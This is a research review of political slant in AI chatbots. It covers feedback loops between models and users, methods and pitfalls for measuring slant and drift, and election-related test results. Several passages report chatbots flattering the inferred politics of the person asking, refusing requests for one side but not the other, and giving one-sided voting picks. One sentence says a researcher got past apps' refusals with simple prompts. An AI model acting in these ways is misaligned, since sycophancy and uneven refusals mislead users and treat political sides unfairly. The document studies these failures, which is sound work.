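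Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied both how AI learns from people's judgments and how it then influences them. First, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

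A new group of 50 people then judged sets of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could revise their own. At the start, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with the classifier, their first answers on each new set, given before they saw the classifier's, were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials. The bias did not grow when other people took the classifier's place.

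The classifier exaggerated the bias in its training data because the data was noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3% bias, it labeled every case "more sad". The same mechanism explains the example of the doctors and nurses.

People also trusted the classifier more because they knew it was an AI. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 17% when the researchers had described it as another person.

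The tasks had correct answers, unlike most political disputes. In a separate experiment, an accurate algorithm made people's judgements more accurate. The researchers also did not complete the feedback loop by training a second classifier on the answers of people the first had influenced.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues describe mathematically what could happen if the loop does close. In their model, one AI and *N* − 1 users estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user makes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI combines all the users' current beliefs and reports the result, and each user combines that report with their own measurements. Nobody corrects for the AI's report already containing the user's own earlier belief, so the same evidence is counted again at every step.

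Two numbers describe trust. The AI multiplies the certainty that each user reports by λ₁, and each user multiplies the certainty that the AI reports by λ₂. A value of 1 means full trust, and 0 means ignoring the other side. One unit of certainty that starts with the AI passes to *N* − 1 users and back, and returns as

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ units.

If the product is at most 1, repeated evidence does not multiply, new measurements eventually outweigh it, and everyone converges on the truth. If the product is above 1, borrowed certainty grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only step by step. Early errors then carry so much weight that later measurements cannot correct them, and the group becomes certain of a false value.

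With one AI and 100 users (*N* = 101), the threshold is λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both are 0.09, the product is 0.81, and 12% of the original unit is left after ten trips. If both are 0.12, the product is 1.44, and the unit grows to 38 after ten trips.

Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition because, with millions of users, almost any fixed amount of trust seems to be enough. But trust may shrink as the group grows, and they acknowledge that a poll of five million strangers can sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gives its users as a whole the weight of one fully trusted source, then λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1), and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then has a much stronger condition, that users trust the AI's stated certainty more than their own. The outcome depends on errors in the early measurements, so their model does not predict a drift to the left or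 the right.

In a simulation that tested the idea with opinions in ordinary language, GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have left the US Supreme Court earlier. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they were close together at about 0.9. On all four topics, the group finished near one end of the scale.

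The simulation shows that such a loop can remove disagreement, but it is weak evidence about people. One model played every part, so its own leaning may have determined which side won. The simulated people had no new evidence to consider and no one else to talk to. Repeating the simulation with several models, and with the two ends of the scale swapped, would help separate the effect of the loop from the model's own leaning.

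### Why users' messages became less varied

Qiu and colleagues analysed real conversations from WildChat, a public log of about 838,000 chats on a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly drawn concepts were in a tree of related ideas. They then tested whether the trend in diversity changed slope on the day the website switched to a new model version, assuming that other influences would change more smoothly.

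On this main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. For the last switch of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results on most of the other measures were unclear. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language and time. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

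The long-term trends also conflict, with the diversity of value-related concepts falling over the year among users of GPT-4 but rising among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest people may have learned to use the models for a wider range of purposes. They also considered whether users had moved certain kinds of tasks from one model to the other, but doubt this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

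Other explanations for the drops are at least as plausible as a feedback loop. A new version may be better at some tasks and attract more of them, or its different answers may prompt different follow-up questions. Either could change people's messages within days. Beliefs should take longer to change, so a bend on the exact day of the switch fits a change in how people use the model better than a change in what they believe. Some users may also have left for competing chatbots, although the researchers point out that competitors' releases did not coincide with the switches.

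The researchers also assume, without testing it, that each new version had learned from messages like these. They describe their evidence as preliminary and say they do not yet know why the drops occurred.

### When users' taste follows the model

The calculations about clicks and ratings assumed that users' preferences stay fixed, in which case those preferences determine where the model ends up. Wei and colleagues instead assume that after each round of picks and retraining, users' preferences shift part of the way towards what the new model produces.

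Without reference data, any answer that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences eventually replaces all the others, and the users end up preferring it. With enough reference data in each round, the loop reaches the same long-run outcome from any starting point.

A simplified version with two answers shows the difference. Suppose the model initially gives the left-leaning answer 55% of the time, but users shown both answers pick it only 45% of the time. After each round, the users' rate moves towards the model's current rate, closing a tenth of the gap in one case and half of it in the other. The reference data stay 55% left-leaning throughout.

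| Reference data in each round | Long-run left-leaning share if taste moves a tenth of the way | If taste moves half of the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 7% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |

If users' taste changes slowly, their mild preference for the right prevails before the model can change it. If their taste changes quickly, the model's early lead changes that preference first. With 10% reference data, the outcome still depends on how quickly taste changes. With 50%, both cases end at the same point, somewhat to the left of the reference data.

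The proof's guarantee holds only if reference data makes up more than five sixths of each round's data, even when users choose almost at random. The required share rises towards 100% as their choices become more consistent. Wei and colleagues note that the formula for this share assumes the worst case and that less is enough in practice.

They tested this on an image generator with ten classes of picture. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. Both runs stayed close to an even mix when 90% of each round's data came from evenly mixed real photos. But the users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model each round, or at most 18% over the experiment. Users with fixed tastes would have produced much the same result, so the main runs are better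 evidence for the effect of reference data than for the effect of changing tastes.

### Which links have been observed outside the laboratory

Some parts of the feedback loop can already be observed. People publish a lot of text written by models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that models wrote 21% of the peer reviews at a recent leading AI conference. Hackenburg and colleagues cite measurements showing that models write a growing share of social media posts. Such posts can enter training data, according to developers' policies.

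Randomised experiments provide good evidence that models change people's opinions and wording. But the participants were mostly paid volunteers, and the researchers usually chose the topic and often chose which side the chatbot took. Researchers do not yet know how strongly ordinary use shifts the political text that people publish.

The last link, from influenced users to a more slanted model, has so far been shown only in equations and simulations. No experiment described here compared a language model trained on political text from people an earlier model had influenced with one trained on text from people who had written alone. Jakesch and colleagues' posts would suit a small version of this test because they come with a control group. For a larger one, Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers use a browser extension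 that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

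## Ways of measuring slant and its change over time

An experiment of that kind would need a way to measure political slant, as would a company that wants to know whether its chatbot has drifted. *AI's Political Architecture* points out that the Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias" but has offered little guidance on how to define or measure it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is no agreed definition. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a model with.

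### Reference points

Anthropic's standard is equal treatment. If users ask for essays in favour of the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies, for example, the essays should be equally thorough. The tester has to decide which requests are counterparts, but not which side is right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs Bernie Sanders with Donald Trump, which many people would accept, but it also pairs empathy with logic, which is harder to defend.

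Another possible standard is public opinion, under which about 60% of a model's answers should support a policy if 60% of people do. Polls supply the target, so no company has to choose it, but the target depends on which population pollsters survey and when. Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead use the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who discuss an issue before recommending a policy. The assembly's views would not necessarily fall midway between left and right.

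A tester can also count the words or arguments given to each side and expect them to be equal. Readers see this as fair, and counting takes little judgement. However, the result depends on how long the answers are allowed to be. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun of a *Washington Post* test that had limited answers to 30 words. Without the limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62.0%, and without any of the test's standing instructions it fell to 34.0%.

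On factual matters, the best available evidence can serve as the reference. This protects accuracy, but evidence alone can't settle whether a wealth tax is fair. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares answers with the values of the German constitution rather than with party positions.

The same model can appear slanted in opposite directions depending on which of these standards is used. Suppose that 97% of studies support a finding, 80% of the public accepts it, and a chatbot affirms it in 90% of its answers. The chatbot's rate is 40 percentage points above an even split and 10 above public opinion, but 7 below the share of studies that support the finding.

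Equal treatment and equal space conflict when a user asks for a persuasive essay for gun control. A one-sided essay passes a test of equal treatment if the model would argue just as well for gun rights, but it fails a test that requires equal space for both sides. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) deals with this conflict by counting one-sided coverage as bias only when the user has not asked for one side.

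### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no reference point is fully neutral. The ideal of neutrality itself puts tolerance and civility above other values. The midpoint between left and right is a moderate position that some people hold and others oppose. Silence helps whichever side is already stronger. No one can verify neutrality either, because the effects of an answer are hard to foresee and the intentions behind it are hard to know. Neutrality is also technically hard to achieve. Models learn from slanted text, and their output is partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

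Fisher and colleagues still consider neutrality worth pursuing because it can be a matter of degree, and they compare eight ways to approximate it. One is for the model to refuse political questions, but this leaves the user without help, and a model that refuses only one side's requests is slanted overall. Another is to present every reasonable view, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may gain undue credibility. Even a factual answer can seem biased. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, replying that they currently get 30% may sound like an endorsement of that figure.

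The argument that slant has no natural zero point is convincing, but it is a weaker objection to measuring drift. Zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, yet a thermometer can still show that a room has warmed. If 60% of a model's answers lean left and 65% of the next version's do, the model has drifted five percentage points to the left, whatever the reference point.

Whether a model's slant has grown depends on the reference it is measured against. A new version of a model can be further from an even split than the old one but closer to the views of a public in which 70% hold the left-leaning position. The reference also has to stay fixed. If public support for a policy rises from 60% to 66% while a model keeps endorsing it 60% of the time, the model appears to move six points away from the public even though it hasn't changed.

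### Questionnaires and forced choices

The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place them on an economic scale and a social one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave language models this test had pressed them to choose an option.

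When the researchers gave the test to ten models without forcing a choice, each left roughly a quarter or more of the statements without a valid answer. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 presented arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore replaces a model's usual answer with one it might rarely give a user.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" the statements, moved it further on the test's map than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

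The researchers then had two models respond in free text, for example as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched its position on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. This suggests that the multiple-choice format makes models more likely to agree with a statement regardless of its content. A questionnaire with more left-leaning than right-leaning statements would then make them look more left-wing than they are. At least two thirds of the switches that affected the economic scale were to the right, which is consistent with this explanation.

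*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models and cites earlier research in which different questionnaires gave the same direction for models' leanings. Röttger and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the two models they tested with ten wordings always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map. A forced-choice questionnaire may therefore identify the direction of a model's slant but mismeasure its size, so it is little help in looking for a small drift. Röttger and colleagues recommend using tests that resemble real use, checking results with many wordings, and limiting claims to the setting tested. The models in their study are now old, and newer ones may be more stable.

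Ceron and colleagues followed part of this advice with their voting-advice statements. They combined six versions of each statement, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, with 12 instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. A model that agrees with everything contradicts itself on the reversed versions, which pulls its score towards zero, but a score near zero can mean either a balanced position or inconsistency. The test is also unlike ordinary use, since few users ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a list of policies.

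### Classifiers and human raters

Free text is closer to real use, but a person or a model has to label it. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label whether an answer agreed with a statement, and its labels matched those of human annotators on at least 99% of 200 answers. These answers were easy to label because the researchers had told the models to take a clear stance.

Ordinary political prose is harder to classify. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that language models often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. Ceron and colleagues' classifier instead missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. Because classifiers err in different directions, there is no standard correction, and researchers have to check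 each classifier on the kind of text they want to label.

Human readers can also judge slant directly. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 ratings of the answers' slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The researchers also asked participants what other questions they would ask a chatbot and added some of these to the study, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works.

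Including raters from both parties is a useful safeguard. If only Republicans find an answer left-leaning, their own politics may be the reason, but this is less likely if Democrats agree. Even so, the ratings measure how an answer looks to Americans. Raters may not notice what an answer omits, and they may mistake an awkward fact for slant. Their standards also change with political debate, so anyone who repeats the study to look for drift should also have the new raters judge some of the old answers.

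### Paired requests

Some slant shows only when two answers are compared, because each might seem reasonable on its own. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for attacks on Islam and on Christianity. The model wrote a long list of harms done by Christianity, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and attributed the harms it did mention to particular societies, movements and interpretations.

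Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. A model grades each pair mainly on even-handedness, meaning whether both answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. It separately scores whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

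OpenAI's test instead measures whether slant in a user's question makes the model's answer slanted. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's reference answers, which were written to illustrate objectivity, still score above zero.

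Both tests focus on American politics, and OpenAI's leaves out answers that rely on web search. Anthropic's covers only single exchanges, so it may miss what happens when a user keeps pushing. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through role-plays in which the pressure to take a stance rose over four stages. The models' commitment averaged 4.47 out of 5 in the role-plays, compared with 3.08 for direct political questions. But their political lean moved by an average of only 0.6 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last. Single questions may therefore be enough to measure the direction of a model's slant, even if they understate how firmly it takes sides.

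These overall scores are more seriously limited for measuring drift, because they don't show which side a model favours. If one version favours the left in 10% of pairs and treats both sides equally in the rest, its even-handedness score is 90%. A later version that favours the right in 10% of pairs also scores 90%, although the slant has reversed. To detect the reversal, the tester has to record which side got the better answer in each pair.

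### Sentiment and helpfulness consistency

Phan and colleagues measure equal treatment with two scores. They insert 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, into templates such as "Argue that X is bad" to make 1,000 pairs of requests.

- **Sentiment consistency** measures whether the two answers use similar rhetoric. A judge reads both together, guided by a list of 38 techniques such as loaded labels and selective scepticism, and rates the difference in treatment as absent, slight or frequent.
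- **Helpfulness consistency** measures whether the model does what the user asked. The judge reads each answer alone and rates it unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

Both scores are averages, given as percentages, and higher is better. A model that answers every request with "this is a complex issue on which people disagree" scores well on sentiment consistency because it treats both sides alike, but it is unhelpful. A model can also score well on helpfulness by arguing whatever it is asked to argue, even if it uses careful statistics for one side and mockery for the other.

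Phan and colleagues say the second failure occurs because each answer manipulates the reader towards the side the request favours. This explanation is incomplete, because two equally manipulative answers would be symmetrical and should pass. Sentiment consistency drops only if the model argues differently for the two sides.

The scores can move in opposite directions. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two stayed at about 52%, so a combined score would have shown almost no change.

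The name "helpfulness consistency" is slightly misleading, because the score is an average and does not measure the gap between the sides. If a partly helpful answer counts as half, a model that fully helps the left and always refuses the right scores 50%, the same as one that partly helps everyone. The first model's one-sided refusals would probably show up in the sentiment score, which is another reason to report both scores.

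The dispute over reference points also applies here, because the list of techniques includes false balance, which means giving equal weight to arguments of unequal strength. If the evidence strongly favours one topic in a pair, a judge could penalise unequal answers for asymmetry and equal ones for false balance.

### AI judges with a slant of their own

Most of these tests use a language model as the judge, and the judge may be slanted too. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. All four used the same definition of neutrality, which requires viewpoints to be represented in fair proportion. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25% neutral. The measured share of biased articles therefore depends on which model is the judge.

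Comparisons were more robust, with all four judges, including Grok, finding more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Their ratings were usually within one point of each other on a five-point scale. The definition of bias came from Wikipedia's own policy and might have favoured Wikipedia, but removing it left 86% of the ratings unchanged in a smaller test. Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human ones, so the ratings could still reflect a slant that all four judges share.

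Khetan and Khetan's calibration shows that judges may share a slant. They chose three judges from across the range of political leanings they had observed in models, and had them score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, respectively. A model with a score of 25 would therefore be less than 10 points to the left of the balanced answer. This correction is tentative because the single balanced answer may itself have leaned left. But the three judges gave that answer nearly the same score, so their agreement does not prove that zero is the centre.

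The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The models grade consistently with each other, but their shared judgments could still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but did not engage with the request, whereas Claude failed them.

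AI judges also have biases unrelated to politics. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists preferences for their own output, for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first. If a new version of a chatbot just writes longer answers, its score could change while its slant stays the same.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests for slant between countries, uses a main judge from a model family that is not under test, rescores everything with a judge from another family, and has human annotators rate a sample. As another check, the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge, which changed the scores only slightly. Hiding party names would be a weaker check, because the arguments usually reveal the party.

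### Measuring drift

To measure drift, a tester gives every version of a model the same questions in the same wordings, with the same temperature and standing instructions and with web search off. The same judge must also score every version's answers. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's sentiment consistency was 26.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and 41.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, so switching judges between versions could make an unchanged model appear to shift by about 15 points. Since companies eventually withdraw old models, testers should keep every answer so that a new judge can rescore the whole series.

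Small drifts also require many answers. If a share *p* of answers leans left, the number needed from each version to detect a change of *d* is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed (the 5% level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size *d* (80% power). For a change of two points near 50%, *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.02, so

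*n* = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0004 = 9,800 answers per version.

When the measured rate is near 50%, reliably detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 39,200 answers per model version, while a ten-point change takes only 392. With 1,350 answers per version, the number of pairs in Anthropic's test, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 5.4 points. A mild preference among users may shift a model by only a point or two per generation, which is too little for a test of that size to detect reliably.

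The formula assumes that all the answers are independent. Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number needed, because questions on which both lean the same way cancel out. If the versions differ on 20% of questions, with 11% moving left and 9% moving right, about 3,900 questions are enough to detect the two-point change. Asking ten questions 980 times each would measure drift on those ten but reveal little about any others. Testing each topic separately keeps opposite drifts from cancelling out, but 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average when nothing has changed.

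Classifier errors make drift look smaller. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85% of left-leaning answers and 85% of right-leaning ones, and every answer leans one way or the other. The left-leaning share it reports is

0.85 × *p* + 0.15 × (1 − *p*) = 0.15 + 0.70 × *p*.

A true rise from 50% to 60% appears as a rise from 50% to 57%, or 70% of its real size. A two-point drift appears as 1.4 points, and detecting it takes about 20,000 answers per version instead of 9,800. Researchers who know the error rates can correct the estimate by subtracting 0.15 and dividing by 0.70, but dividing also enlarges the random error, so they still need the extra answers.

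### Measuring amplification

To measure amplification, a researcher has to compare a model's output with its training data, ideally using the same classifier for both. In the earlier example, the data are 55% left-leaning and the output is 65% left-leaning, so their slants are 10 and 30 points. The 85%-accurate classifier would measure these as 7 and 21 points. Both figures are too small, but the output still has three times the slant of the data.

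Measuring the training data and the model's output with different instruments can make the slant appear to change when it has not. Suppose a model exactly inherits a slant of 30 points. If human readers label the data without error and the classifier labels the output, the slant appears to fall from 30 points to 21. Ceron and colleagues used a classifier for the training data and a questionnaire for the models, so even directly comparing the sizes of the two sets of stances would not have settled whether the models amplified the slant.

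Using the same classifier on the training data and the model's output can still give misleading results if it is more accurate on one than the other. Suppose it correctly labels 85% of untidy forum posts and 95% of a chatbot's clearer prose. If both have a true slant of 10 points, the measured slant would be 7 points for the posts and 9 for the chatbot, falsely suggesting amplification of nearly 30%. To rule this out, researchers need human labels for samples of both the training data and the model's output, so that they can estimate the classifier's error rates on each.

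## What tests of deployed chatbots have found

From 2023 to 2025, almost every published test placed chatbots left of centre. David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests in 2023, and 14 of them indicated left-leaning views, according to *POW* (2025). The same review describes a study in which ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the US, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports a later study in which researchers asked 43 models about the 2024 US presidential race, and 76% preferred the Democratic side.

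In the study of 24 models by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, American readers also saw nearly all the answers to 18 of the 30 original questions as left-leaning. Stanford GSB reports that this was true of both Democrats and Republicans. *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that the readers judged Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that chatbots adjust their answers to the asker's apparent politics, so part of the lean they show on questionnaires may reflect the tester's inferred politics. The results from 2026 are less uniform and depend heavily on what researchers ask a chatbot to do.

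### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. Most of the proposals came from voting-advice questionnaires. The researchers paired each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and gave each task a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable framing. This produced 148,302 Swedish texts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2512, Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest (May 2026 version). Another model scored each text from 2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against).

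With the neutral framing, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, and Grok did so on nine. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 proposals. It also differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
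| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |

On average, the other five models supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals come from opposite camps. They seem to have argued for whatever proposal they were given. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model wrote mostly against any proposal under the neutral framing. Grok's opposition to a third legal gender is therefore better evidence of a conservative lean than its support for a burqa ban.

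Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) found that all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, although Grok was almost exactly as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant.

The distances are also hard to interpret. The researchers coded parties' positions as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero. A model that wrote only balanced texts would always score 0, so its distance from a party would depend only on how firmly that party had answered. For example, the distance would be 1.5 if half the party's answers were "completely agree" or "completely disagree". GPT's distances, from 1.52 to 1.78, may reflect the parties' firmness more than GPT's politics. Human coders had also not finished the planned check of the labels when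 the paper appeared.

### Forced choices in the US midterms

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the American midterm elections. It told the models to give one name and not to hedge. On 21 October 2026, Convovo asked the question three times for each of 479 races through the companies' developer interfaces, with web search on. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) took the counts from Convovo's public data.

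| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers that chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Favoured party | Democrats, 1,082 | Republicans, 952 |
| Share of two-party choices | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Share of all answers | 75.3% | 66.2% |

Local opinion had limited influence on which candidates the chatbots picked. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's report.

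OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", neither of which reflects what people experience in ChatGPT. The consumer apps for both models did refuse the question, so the 97% figure does not describe ChatGPT's usual answers. But the objection does not explain why GPT's choices overwhelmingly favored one party. Parikh later got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and their recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

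### Why the results look so different

Unlike a piece of writing, a forced choice can't show how strongly a model favors one side. Suppose a model's preference in each race is a number from −1 (Republican) to 1 (Democrat), and that over many races these numbers form a bell curve with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Essays that express the same preferences will lean only slightly to the left. But when forced to choose, the model will pick the Democrat in 97.7% of races, because zero is two standard deviations below the average. Convovo's percentages could therefore reflect either a mild lean or a strong one.

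Nearly all of the 479 races are also between a Democrat and a Republican, so a preference for one party can determine hundreds of answers. Swedish proposals on taxes, nuclear power and prisons divide the parties in different ways, and leanings on separate issues can cancel out in the average.

But forced choices do not always produce extreme results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and had them vote on 48 real referenda, using the government's official summaries. On the questionnaire, eight leading models tended to agree more with parties further to the left, with an average correlation between party position and agreement of −0.77. On the referenda, the average correlation was 0.34, and most models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Models may agree with a general principle, such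 as a national minimum wage, but no longer agree when they read a specific law.

Two models mostly opposed change. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 referenda, and Mistral Large on eight. Grok rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 97.9% of the time, but this may partly reflect memorization, since the votes took place from March 2021 to March 2026 and many of the results could have been in its training data.

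Results on questions about parties can also differ by country. Before Spain's November 2026 election, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and Science4Insights asked six assistants 61 questions in four languages, such as which party handles immigration best. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that 10.2% of the 1,464 answers recommended a party directly. Grok did so in 40.6% of its answers, ChatGPT in 14.3%, and Claude and Gemini in less than 1%.

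In Spain, ChatGPT recommended the Socialists nearly half the time. Grok's recommendations were more evenly spread, with about 20% each for the Socialists and the conservative People's Party. So although Grok favoured Republicans in the American test, it did not show a comparable preference for the Spanish right. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties when asked for voting advice, and that their general positions were centrist or left of centre.

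### Unequal treatment of paired requests

A model can avoid recommending anyone and still argue better for one side. The table gives the scores Phan and colleagues report for sentiment consistency (how even the rhetoric is) and helpfulness consistency (how even the help is). GPT-5.5 judged the answers, including its own.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
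| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

One Grok model ranks highest in the table for sentiment consistency and the other ranks lowest, so a product's name is a poor guide to how evenly its next version will treat the two political sides. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Grok 4.3 scored 53%, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these scores shows which side a model treated better.

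Another way to examine the lean is to ask chatbots for numerical scores. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5 score 40 actions by recent American presidents, on a scale from −5 to 5, for their long-term effect on the country. The averages were 2.65 for Obama, 2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first administration and −2.95 for his second. All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order.

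These scores are further from zero than the Swedish essays would suggest, although nobody forced the models to choose a side. They don't measure only slant, because a low score can also reflect a judgement about evidence. Claude Opus 5 also helped select the 40 actions, and a different list might have given different averages.

### What has changed between versions

Comparing older results with newer ones does not measure drift, because the questions changed along with the models. A few studies have repeated the same test. According to Vasilyev's summary, Nogueira and colleagues queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right and more hedging. The drift often coincided with new releases. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire and found that six pairs moved in one direction and six in the other.

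Hedging could explain part of this difference. Suppose 70% of a model's answers lean left, 20% lean right and 10% are balanced, which is a slant of 50 points. If a new version gives balanced answers 40% of the time and keeps the same ratio of left to right in the rest, its slant falls to 33 points. The model would score further right without giving any more right-leaning answers. Barmettler's questionnaire offered four answers with no neutral option, so it would probably miss this kind of change.

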